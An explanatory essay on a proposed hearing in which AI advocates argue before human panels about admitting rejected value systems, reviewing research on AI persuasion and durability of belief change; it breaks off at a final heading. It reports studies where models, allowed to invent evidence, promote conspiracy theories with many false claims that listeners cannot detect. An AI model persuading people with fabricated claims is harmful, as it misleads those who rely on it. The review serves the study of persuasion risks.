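# Persuasion gaps between AI advocates and the humans who judge their arguments

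## What is an AI advocate for a rejected value system, and who judges its case?

An AI advocate for a rejected value system is an AI system assigned to argue that a set of aims and moral commitments deserves some share of the long-term future, after other people have proposed to give it none. A second AI system argues the opposite, and human adjudicators hear both and decide. This arrangement is only a proposal. No court, government or company holds such hearings, and no body has the authority to act on their verdicts. However, researchers have measured some of the things its success would depend on. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems already change people's minds more than skilled human persuaders do, so the advocates in such a hearing might be far more capable than the people who judge them.

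The proposal is part of a wider discussion about what happens if humanity gains the technology to settle and use other star systems. Whoever holds power at that point will decide, deliberately or by default, what their resources are used for. A value system here is a set of aims and moral commitments that people or AI systems want the future to reflect. Only value systems that are admitted get a share of resources or influence.

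### Sharing the future among rival values

People with opposed moral views can often do better by bargaining than by fighting. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes trades that are possible only because the parties' moral views differ. In its main example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat, and each thinks the world is better for the deal. Even direct opponents can trade. If one colleague is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and another $1,000 to a gun control charity, both may prefer to send the money to Oxfam instead. The main practical obstacle is trust, since Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping his side of the deal and would not have given up meat anyway.

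*Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) extends this reasoning to the whole accessible universe. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each would get a future close to the best it can imagine. Another Forethought essay suggests a similar split, in which current values govern nearby space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. The gains shrink when both sides want each additional galaxy as much as the one before and want to use it in incompatible ways. But many views are easy to satisfy, and Forethought argues that giving those views even a small fraction of all resources would achieve a near-best future by their standards while taking very little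 from anyone else.

That is a strong argument for being generous with small shares, but there are two reasons to consider excluding some groups. First, Ord notes that a moral trade improves the world only in the view of the people who make it. It can make things worse for outsiders, or worse on the correct moral view if there is one. Ord thinks such general harm is unlikely so long as people of all views take part, but the worry is harder to dismiss for a group that wants others to suffer. Second, a small share could still do great harm. Forethought points out, in discussing groups that threaten one another, that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. The same is presumably true of resources spent on cruelty for its own sake.

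The people who exclude a group have a stake in the decision, though, because whatever they deny that group stays available to everyone else, including themselves. A Forethought essay lists concentrated power among the obstacles to a good future, along with majorities banning things that they do not especially value but minorities value highly. The excluders may also be sincerely wrong. People brought up with modern values will tend to rate them above older ones, as the same essay notes, and would do so whether or not those values were correct. A majority that excludes whatever it finds repugnant is relying on the same kind of judgement.

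### The hearing

The proposed safeguard requires the majority to listen before it decides. For example, a panel of twelve people might have to rule on the doctrine that a hereditary lower class should suffer for the glory of its rulers. The doctrine's adherents ask for one percent of resources. One AI advocate studies the doctrine and presents the best case for admitting it, whatever its own conclusion would be. Another presents the best case for excluding it. The panel reads the opening statements, questions both advocates in text, and votes.

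The advocate for admission could stress that ninety-nine percent of resources remain for everyone else, that many past societies took hereditary rank for granted, and that the panel members' revulsion comes partly from their upbringing. The advocate for exclusion could reply that the lower class never agreed to anything. The members of that class do not exist yet, so they cannot testify, and the advocate for exclusion has to speak for them. Forethought makes the general point that past movements against subjugation relied on the victims' own protests and arguments, but farmed chickens cannot organise, and a designer could build digital minds that never complain about their servitude.

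Few people would want to spend months making the best case for a rejected value system, and those who would are likely to be its believers, who may argue it badly. An AI advocate could do the work cheaply and thoroughly for every challenged group. Humans give the verdict because, if an AI system also decided, the panel would have handed over the choice of values that the hearing was supposed to inform.

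The Catholic Church has long had a related office, the Promoter of the Faith, popularly known as the devil's advocate. According to Gray (2015), in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith*, by the thirteenth century the Church was investigating proposed saints by having two opposed parties argue before an impartial judge, and the opposing role eventually fell to the promoter. Gray gives the first stable holder of the office as Antonio Cerri, whom Pope Urban VIII named on 2 January 1631, though popular accounts date the office to 1587. Burtsell (1907), in *Advocatus Diaboli*, says the promoter had to write down every possible argument against the candidate, including slight ones. Fanning (1911), in *Promotor Fidei*, explains that he also had to suggest natural explanations for miracles and selfish motives for apparently heroic deeds, and that the cause could not proceed until his objections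 had been satisfactorily answered. John Paul II (1983), in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, made the promoter the chairman of a meeting of theologians, with a vote in it, and the present law no longer explicitly requires him to oppose anyone. Despite the nickname, his counterpart in the imagined hearing is the advocate for exclusion, since he argued against letting somebody in. He was also much the same sort of person as those he addressed. Prospero Lambertini held the post for twenty years and later, as Pope Benedict XIV, had the final say on such cases.

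### Two gaps and two errors

An AI advocate and a human adjudicator could not swap places like that. A capability gap is a difference in knowledge, speed and persuasive skill, and there can be two such gaps in the hearing.

The first gap is between the advocates. If the doctrine's adherents can afford only an old model while their opponents run the newest one, the vote may reflect the quality of the models more than the merits of the doctrine. The natural remedy is to give both sides equally capable advocates, but running the same model on both sides may not achieve this. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for, and could therefore tilt a contest even when everyone has equal access. A model trained to avoid defending cruelty might argue poorly for this doctrine and very well against it.

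The second gap is between the advocates and the twelve people on the panel, and matching the advocates with each other does nothing to reduce it. Both advocates may know far more than the panel and make claims faster than anyone on it can check them. This may be harmless if each advocate exposes the other's errors and the panel can follow the exchange. But if the panel can't follow the dispute, its members may vote on something other than the merits, such as which side sounds more familiar. Either outcome is possible when the advocates are equally matched, so finding out which is more likely takes experiments with actual judges.

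The panel can also err by giving a share to a value system that is abhorrent (false admission) or by denying a share to one that is not (false exclusion). Both terms assume that a value system can be abhorrent in fact, whatever the panel believes, and philosophers disagree about what would make it so. In the example, false admission would mean generations of people who suffer by design. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so one percent of that galaxy alone would give their rulers at least a billion star systems. It would be a false exclusion if the doctrine's opponents had misdescribed it and the "suffering" were a harsh religious discipline that any member could leave. The panel would then be taking away nearly everything the adherents care about to save everyone else one percent.

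Voting rules trade wrongful exclusions against wrongful admissions. Requiring ten votes out of twelve to exclude protects unpopular groups but also admits more abhorrent ones. If an advocate for admission becomes more persuasive without having a better case, the effect is similar to lowering the bar for admission. Good advocacy could reduce both errors only by helping the adjudicators tell which value systems should be excluded. How to balance the errors is a moral question, because it depends on how heavily bad outcomes weigh against good ones, and Forethought thinks it right to be highly uncertain about which view of value is correct.

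### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from one type of experiment. In the main studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, using the average of three questions. Software then assigned them at random to a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, or to a control group whose members chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of fourteen minutes. Everyone then rated the proposal again. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had used the same basic measure with 76,977 participants and 707 political issues. In its simplest form it is:

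persuasive effect = average final rating in the persuasion group − average final rating in the control group

The result is in percentage points. People's answers drift a little whenever they face the same question twice, and subtracting the control group's drift corrects for this. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, and the 2026 analysis also adjusts for each person's first rating.

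Suppose researchers tried this with the doctrine of the suffering lower class. People's average agreement that it should have its one percent might start at 8. If it rises to 21 after they talk to the advocate for admission, while the control group averages 9, the persuasive effect is the 12-point difference between the groups. Establishing this would take far more than twelve people, because a few unusual people can swing a small group's average. The 2026 studies were designed to include about a thousand conversations with each type of human persuader.

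The same average shift can produce different numbers of votes. If all twelve panel members moved from 9 to 21, none would be close to supporting admission. If nine stayed at 9 and three jumped to 57, the average would also be 21, but there might be three votes to admit. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports one result both as an average shift and as votes. A single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This was equivalent to a shift of 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500. Opinion on basic income is fairly unsettled, so many people were probably already close to changing their vote. The same average shift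 should change fewer votes on a doctrine that nearly everyone rejects.

For eight weeks, some of the same experiment's 3,160 participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of the one open conversation, and it never mentioned basic income to 40 percent of the people assigned to it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracies, because in ordinary life few people sit down to let a machine argue with them. Adjudicators at a hearing would do that, so the larger effect of the open conversation seems the better guide. It is still imperfect, since the persuader had no opponent in any of these experiments.

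Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their questions with 2,782 participants five to ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations they could follow up, the effect of AI persuasion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 experiments, which used an earlier model and waited only a month, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained. The timing of the vote could therefore matter a good deal. A panel that votes on the day of the hearing votes when the effect is close to its largest, and a permanent verdict stands even if the adjudicators have mostly returned to their old opinions by the following year.

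## How far can AI systems out-persuade people?

The most direct evidence comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, which included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, the persuader tried to win a stranger over to one of ten positions on British policy. In the fourth, the persuader tried to get the stranger to donate to charity. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

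### The human competition

Some of the human persuaders were ordinary users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Others had won a four-round online persuasion tournament. The 56 with the strongest credentials were debaters recruited from world championship competition. Experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and the debaters practiced with real listeners for about an hour and a half. There were also cash bonuses of £1,000 to compete for.

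AI was more persuasive than every human group. It led the elite debaters by 4.6 points on the 100-point scale by the main estimate, and by 6.0 points counting only the AI systems in the debaters' own experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the typical spread among persuaders within a group was less than a point, so a few exceptional debaters were not raising the average. No individual human was more persuasive than AI. So if believers in a rejected doctrine argued for it themselves against an AI opponent, finding a gifted speaker would probably not make up the difference, at least in text.

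In the second experiment, 43 debaters received coaching through a software tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They still lost by 4.1 points. The researchers also handicapped the AI by limiting its messages to roughly the length of a debater's and making it wait about a minute and a half before each reply. With these limits, the AI did 4.2 points worse, which left it level with the coached debaters.

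| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The first row comes from a different experiment than the second and third, so the drop from 6.0 to 4.1 is only a rough guide to how much the coaching helped.

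The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, because competitive debaters may be better at winning debates than at changing minds. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers and saw the issues a week beforehand. They moved listeners by 6.9 points compared with the control group. AI moved listeners 5.9 points further than the canvassers did, making its total effect nearly twice as large.

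In the fourth experiment, the canvassers tried to persuade people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity they knew well because their firm had raised more than £800,000 for it. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and AI raised it by about 21 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that choices about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donation decisions. That seems right, and a permanent decision about somebody's share of the future is even less like the choice in this experiment. The result is useful mainly because it shows that AI can change what people do as well as the ratings they give.

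Of the listeners who initially opposed the position they heard defended, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to people in the various human groups. But these listeners include people who were only mildly opposed. An adjudicator who begins at 8, like the average panel member in the earlier example, would have to move more than forty points to support the position, so the 48 percent figure is not the chance of converting her.

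Much of the lead also disappears with time. By the follow-up, at a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans', since AI kept 14 percent of its original effect and the humans kept 5 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the opposite, because people who accept a long, rapid message without examining it closely tend not to hold on to their new opinion.

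### Why AI is ahead

The handicapped AI was the same kind of system with the same instructions, but slowing it down and shortening its messages removed its lead over the coached debaters. So the lead probably depends on how much text, and how many checkable claims, a persuader can deliver in a given time.

Hackenburg and colleagues think factual claims matter most. They used software to extract every checkable factual claim and then searched the web for evidence on each one. Unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, while AI held to human length and speed made about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they no longer found a clear difference between AI and humans. The number of claims also predicted persuasion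 better than the number of words did.

Listeners' ratings fit this account better than the idea that AI wins through charm. When the researchers slowed the AI down, its scores for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned each fell by almost 12 points. Its scores for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to fell by about half as much, and listeners found the slower version more human.

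This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the tie itself. The researchers assigned the speed and length limits at random, so they can be confident that the limits reduced persuasion. But the limits changed several things at once, and they did not assign the number of claims at random. Results from elsewhere also fit less well. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) roughly halved the length of an AI system's replies to people who believed conspiracy theories, without weakening the replies' effect. A few well-chosen facts may be enough when the listener has just explained why she believes something.

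It is also unclear why making more claims should be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possibilities, which their data can't distinguish. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or people might treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The difference matters for adjudicators because a panel that hears more claims is responding to their content in the first two cases, but only to their number in the third. An advocate could produce a long list of claims for any conclusion.

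The findings on accuracy somewhat support the more worrying reading. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect. Listeners could hardly tell them apart. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

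A panel of similar people, working without help, would therefore be a poor check on false statements. If an adjudicator took five minutes to check each claim, checking the 37 claims from a single fourteen-minute conversation would take her about three hours. She would need about six hours if the opposing advocate made as many claims.

### Training, prompting and size

For a hearing, it also matters how much AI systems differ from each other in persuasiveness. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the better source on this because they compared 19 models. Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size, and differed only in the further training OpenAI gave them, were 3.5 points apart.

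The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. In the most effective method, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would move the person's opinion most. The second model had learned to make these predictions from 56,283 earlier conversations. The method added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models, which had averaged 7.3, but only about 0.6 points to that of leading commercial models. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024.

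The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Prompts to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to listen patiently as some canvassers do, did worse than the simple prompt. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point on average. This is mildly reassuring, since many people fear that an AI system will find each adjudicator's personal weakness, but it may only mean that these models were not yet good at doing so.

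The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 percent of them were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. If that holds generally, an honest side would lose little persuasiveness if advocates were forbidden to lie.

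Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and prompt would have an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Adding 26 points to an adjudicator's starting rating of 8 gives 34, which is still well on the side of exclusion. This calculation deserves little weight, because some people can shift much more than the average and newer models may be more persuasive.

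### When the listener argues back

In most of these conversations, the listener did not have to defend a position. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran something closer to a formal debate in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They randomly assigned 900 Americans to argue for or against a proposition, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, in a ten-minute written debate. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Both sides wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and the researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the opponent's side.

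In some debates the opponent also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without it, GPT-4 and humans were statistically indistinguishable. The original article also claimed that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal information than without it, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that an AI system can out-argue ordinary people, but weak evidence that personal information is the reason.

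GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more than it did. The length of its arguments therefore can't explain why it matched them, or why it beat them when it had the personal data. Its opponents were ordinary participants, though, not experts. People mostly became more attached to the side they had been told to argue, except when they faced a GPT-4 that had the personal data. Having to make a case seems to protect people somewhat from the opposing one. Adjudicators at a hearing who mostly read and ask questions would have less of this protection.

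The adjudicators would also know that the advocates were machines, but this might not make them more careful. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI system wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many people apparently regard an AI system's position as fixed, and so see little point in disputing it. Adjudicators would have a stronger reason to push back when the subject is the doctrine of a suffering caste rather than exercise, but telling them that an advocate is an AI still seems a poor substitute for scrutinizing its arguments.

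### From paid strangers to adjudicators

Some commentators doubt that laboratory results like these are a good guide to persuasion in the real world. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the difficult part is getting someone's attention. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that when one American campaign sent voters messages from an AI chatbot, only 1.7 percent of them responded. Linch's best guess is that AI systems are somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, defined broadly and with real-world impact given more weight than experiments.

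Adjudicators have to listen, so this objection matters less for a hearing than for an election. The experiments may even understate an advocate's influence, since a hearing might run for days.

Tadepalli also argues that people who volunteer to discuss an issue with a stranger probably don't feel very strongly about it, and this concern does apply to a hearing. Adjudicators might resemble those volunteers if they are chosen for their willingness to hear unpopular views. But they would be ruling on value systems that most people find repugnant, while the ten positions in the 2026 experiments were ordinary matters of British policy. Salvi and colleagues did separate their topics by how strongly people felt. On the topics that aroused the strongest opinions, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data was no longer statistically significant. The estimate was still positive and very uncertain,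 so this result doesn't show that strong opinions eliminate the advantage.

Policy questions also involve many facts. An advocate for a new tax can cite revenue, prices and the experience of other countries. Dozens of facts can't settle whether people should suffer for the glory of their rulers, though an advocate could still cite facts about history or about how the panel acquired its moral reactions. It is hard to predict whether a persuader that relies on citing many facts would be weaker on such a question, or would steer the discussion towards the parts where that approach helps.

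It is also unknown how well expert adjudicators would resist persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited experts to do the persuading, but they did not recruit expert listeners or try to persuade the debaters. Someone who is good at constructing arguments might be better than average at seeing through them. A panel could select members for that skill, or give them time and research assistance. The study's participants had none of these advantages. They were paid about £12 an hour, had no responsibility for the outcome, and replied to each message as it came.

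The largest difference remains that the persuaders had no opponent. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. An older model, Llama 3.1 405B, took part in 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and five independent raters judged each debate. The AI won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and other aspects of presentation, but about the same on evidence and originality. The raters' own opinions tended to shift towards whichever side they thought had won.

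AI's even record against good debaters doesn't show that an opponent cancels its advantage, because the comparison involves different models and different tasks. It also doesn't include a contest between two AI systems, which is what an adjudicator would face. If each advocate could move her by 14 points on its own, subtracting one effect from the other would leave her where she began, but one-sided conversations can't show whether opposing effects combine that way.

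## Does belief change produced by AI last, and does it favour the truth?

Most of AI's effect on opinions about British policy was gone ten months later. Changes in belief in conspiracy theories seem to last longer. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes two experiments on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Most of them spent about eight minutes discussing their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and their belief in it fell by about a fifth. It had not recovered two months later.

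This is encouraging up to a point, because a verdict on someone's share of the future should rest on lasting opinions. But the AI in these experiments argued against theories that were nearly all false. When researchers later had AI systems argue for such theories, they were about equally persuasive.

### The conspiracy dialogues

Each participant described a theory they found credible and the evidence for it. The model condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The model then received the participant's rating and reasons, with instructions to argue the person out of the belief. They exchanged messages for three rounds. A control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone then rated their sentence again.

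Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27 percent of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The conversations had a smaller effect on people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview, but their belief still fell by about 6 points.

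The evidence on durability comes from the first experiment, whose participants rated their belief again after ten days and after two months. These ratings did not differ significantly from the ones they gave straight after the conversation. About 14 percent did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

It isn't clear why these changes lasted when changes in policy opinion did not. The shorter follow-up, two months rather than ten, doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because the effects in some of the policy experiments shrank by more than half within a month. Perhaps a factual question can be settled in a way that a political one can't. Someone who learns why a building collapsed may never hear another argument about it, whereas arguments about taxes are in the news every week. If that is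 the reason, a change in a panel's opinion of a value system might fade as changes in policy opinion do, because the adjudicators would keep encountering arguments on both sides.

### The expression of concern

In June 2026 *Science* issued an editorial expression of concern about the article it had published, a formal warning to readers of a possible problem. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults. The article and the code that analysed the data used different rules for screening out participants, and a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers had returned to the raw data, corrected the analysis and reported that the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was evaluating this work.

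In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the paper's conclusions would change. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told the website that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

On 29 September 2026 the researchers added corrected data to the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The corrected main analyses cover 2,044 people with complete data and still show belief falling by about 20 percent, with the effect lasting at two months. The researchers call the corrected tables final and have prepared replacement supplementary materials for the article, so the correction seems nearly complete, but it is unclear whether *Science* has formally closed its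 evaluation. The effects in points given above come from the original analysis and may change slightly. The main finding seems fairly safe, especially given the work at Dartmouth.

### Which part of the dialogue mattered

In the *Just the Facts* experiment, Costello and colleagues assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of a conversation with an AI. Shortening the AI's replies did not weaken them. The AI also reduced belief when the researchers told participants that it was trying to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate it, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when the researchers prompted it to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

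The speaker's identity seems to matter much less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 955 people in which the dialogues also worked on those who thought they were talking to a person. Appeals to the listener's values also seem to add little. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI that tailored its arguments to their values reduced this belief, but no more than one that tailored its information to them.

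*Just the Facts* found that people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, roughly a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, changed their minds more. One would want an adjudicator to have this trait. It helps if the evidence she hears is sound, but it might also make her easier to mislead.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, August 2026) reports two experiments on new conspiracy theories, when facts are often scarce. The first, with 472 people, took place 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. The second, with 1,042 people, took place about a week after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, the AI reduced people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points compared with a control group and about 6 points compared with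 people who read a list of the known facts.

That is roughly half the effect of the 2024 dialogues. Almost nothing was known about the Trump gunman's motives at the time, so the AI relied less on evidence than it had with older theories. It more often urged people to be cautious, asked them questions, and told them to rely on credible sources. This is consistent with *Just the Facts* if pointing out that a theory lacks support counts as counterevidence. But an advocate can urge caution about almost any conclusion. Nobody can know yet how a society built on the doctrine of a suffering lower class would turn out, so the advocate for admission could also ask the panel not to judge too early.

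The longer-term results were mixed. When a second gunman appeared at one of Trump's properties two months after the first attempt, people who had completed the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people. The Kirk dialogue had no detectable effect on beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later, although its participants scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy belief.

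### Why lasting change may still be mistaken

In the 2024 experiments, the AI was both persuasive and accurate. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. People may have changed their minds because the claims were true, or because they sounded like facts. The experiments could not separate these explanations, since hardly anyone heard convincing falsehoods.

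There was a small hint that the AI's persuasion favoured the truth. About 1 percent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The AI did not reduce their belief, and the difference from its effect on belief in the other theories was statistically significant. But this group was only about two dozen people, and the effect for them alone could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

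A lasting change in belief isn't necessarily a change towards the truth either. Many participants had presumably believed their conspiracy theories for years before the experiment, and that did not make the theories true. A belief can last because it is well supported, or because nobody with better information challenges it.

The organisers of a hearing could have the panel vote twice, two months apart, and count only the second vote. That would filter out enthusiasm that fades in a few weeks, but it would do much less about false beliefs that last. If the advocate for admission had convinced the panel of a falsehood, such as that members of the lower class could leave whenever they liked, the panel might well still believe it at the second vote unless someone had corrected it.

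### Arguing for the conspiracy

In the 2024 article, Costello and colleagues named the relative power of true and false arguments as a key open question. Either result was plausible. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and people tend to find strong arguments more convincing than weak ones. But an AI that is free to invent evidence can produce whatever would be most convincing.

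Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against the theory. Starting with undecided people allowed a fair comparison, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. The researchers didn't include a control group because earlier studies had found almost no change among people who talked about something else.

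The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, and the second used the standard version. The third added an instruction to argue accurately. The fourth used leading models of early 2026 with their normal safeguards. In every experiment except the third, the prompt allowed the AI to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
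|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the difference between promoting theories and debunking them was small and not statistically significant. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok did somewhat better at promoting theories, and Gemini did better at debunking them. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true. So truth doesn't seem to give a reliable advantage on average when one side speaks alone and may say anything.

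Conspiracy theories may be a hard test for the truth, because believers have spent decades collecting material that appears to support them, which a newly invented falsehood would lack. This makes the experiment more relevant to a hearing, because doctrines that have survived for centuries usually have able defenders, and an AI advocate could draw on everything they wrote.

Inventing more evidence did not clearly make a model more persuasive. Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, yet Claude raised belief more. The two models differ in many other ways, but this result fits the earlier finding that telling a model to make up information did not increase its persuasiveness.

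Listeners' impressions were also a poor guide. In the first experiment, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it was promoting a theory than when it was debunking one (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale), and said they had learned more new information. They thought the two equally unbiased. The second experiment gave similar results. However, when Costello and colleagues combined all four experiments and left out conversations in which the AI had not followed its instructions, overall ratings were higher for the debunking AI, so it is unclear which direction people generally prefer. A separate team at Penn State and the University of Georgia found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when what it said was "ridiculously wrong", as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

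### Where the truth did better

The averages do not show that large changes in belief were more common after debunking. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Promoting a theory more often persuaded people that there might be something in it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to give it up almost entirely. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the same pattern appeared in the later experiments. The scale may explain part of it, because participants started at about 55 on average and so had slightly more room to fall than to rise.

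Even at face value, the difference is modest. Suppose an undecided adjudicator hears one advocate and moves 40 points. If she thought beforehand that the advocate's case was equally likely to be true or false, the figures of 16 and 7 percent imply about a 70 percent chance that she has moved towards the truth. That leaves about a 30 percent chance of error on a decision that may be permanent.

Corrections worked well. After the conversation, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then went through the transcript with them and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before they had talked to any AI. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below that starting level. In the fourth, the researchers gave the same treatment to people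 who had heard the case against their theory, and the effect of the debunking persisted.

A hearing would not reproduce these conditions. The correcting AI could read the first AI's instructions, the researchers had announced that the first AI might have deceived people, and the first AI had no chance to reply. An opposing advocate in a hearing would have to persuade the adjudicators without this help, while its opponent defended every claim. Experiments on debate between AI systems examine that situation.

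The corrections, which ethics clearly required, came within minutes, so the study could not show whether a false belief would have lasted two months. The 2024 result shows that people can keep a well-founded change of mind, but there is no matching measurement for an unfounded one.

### Telling the AI to be accurate

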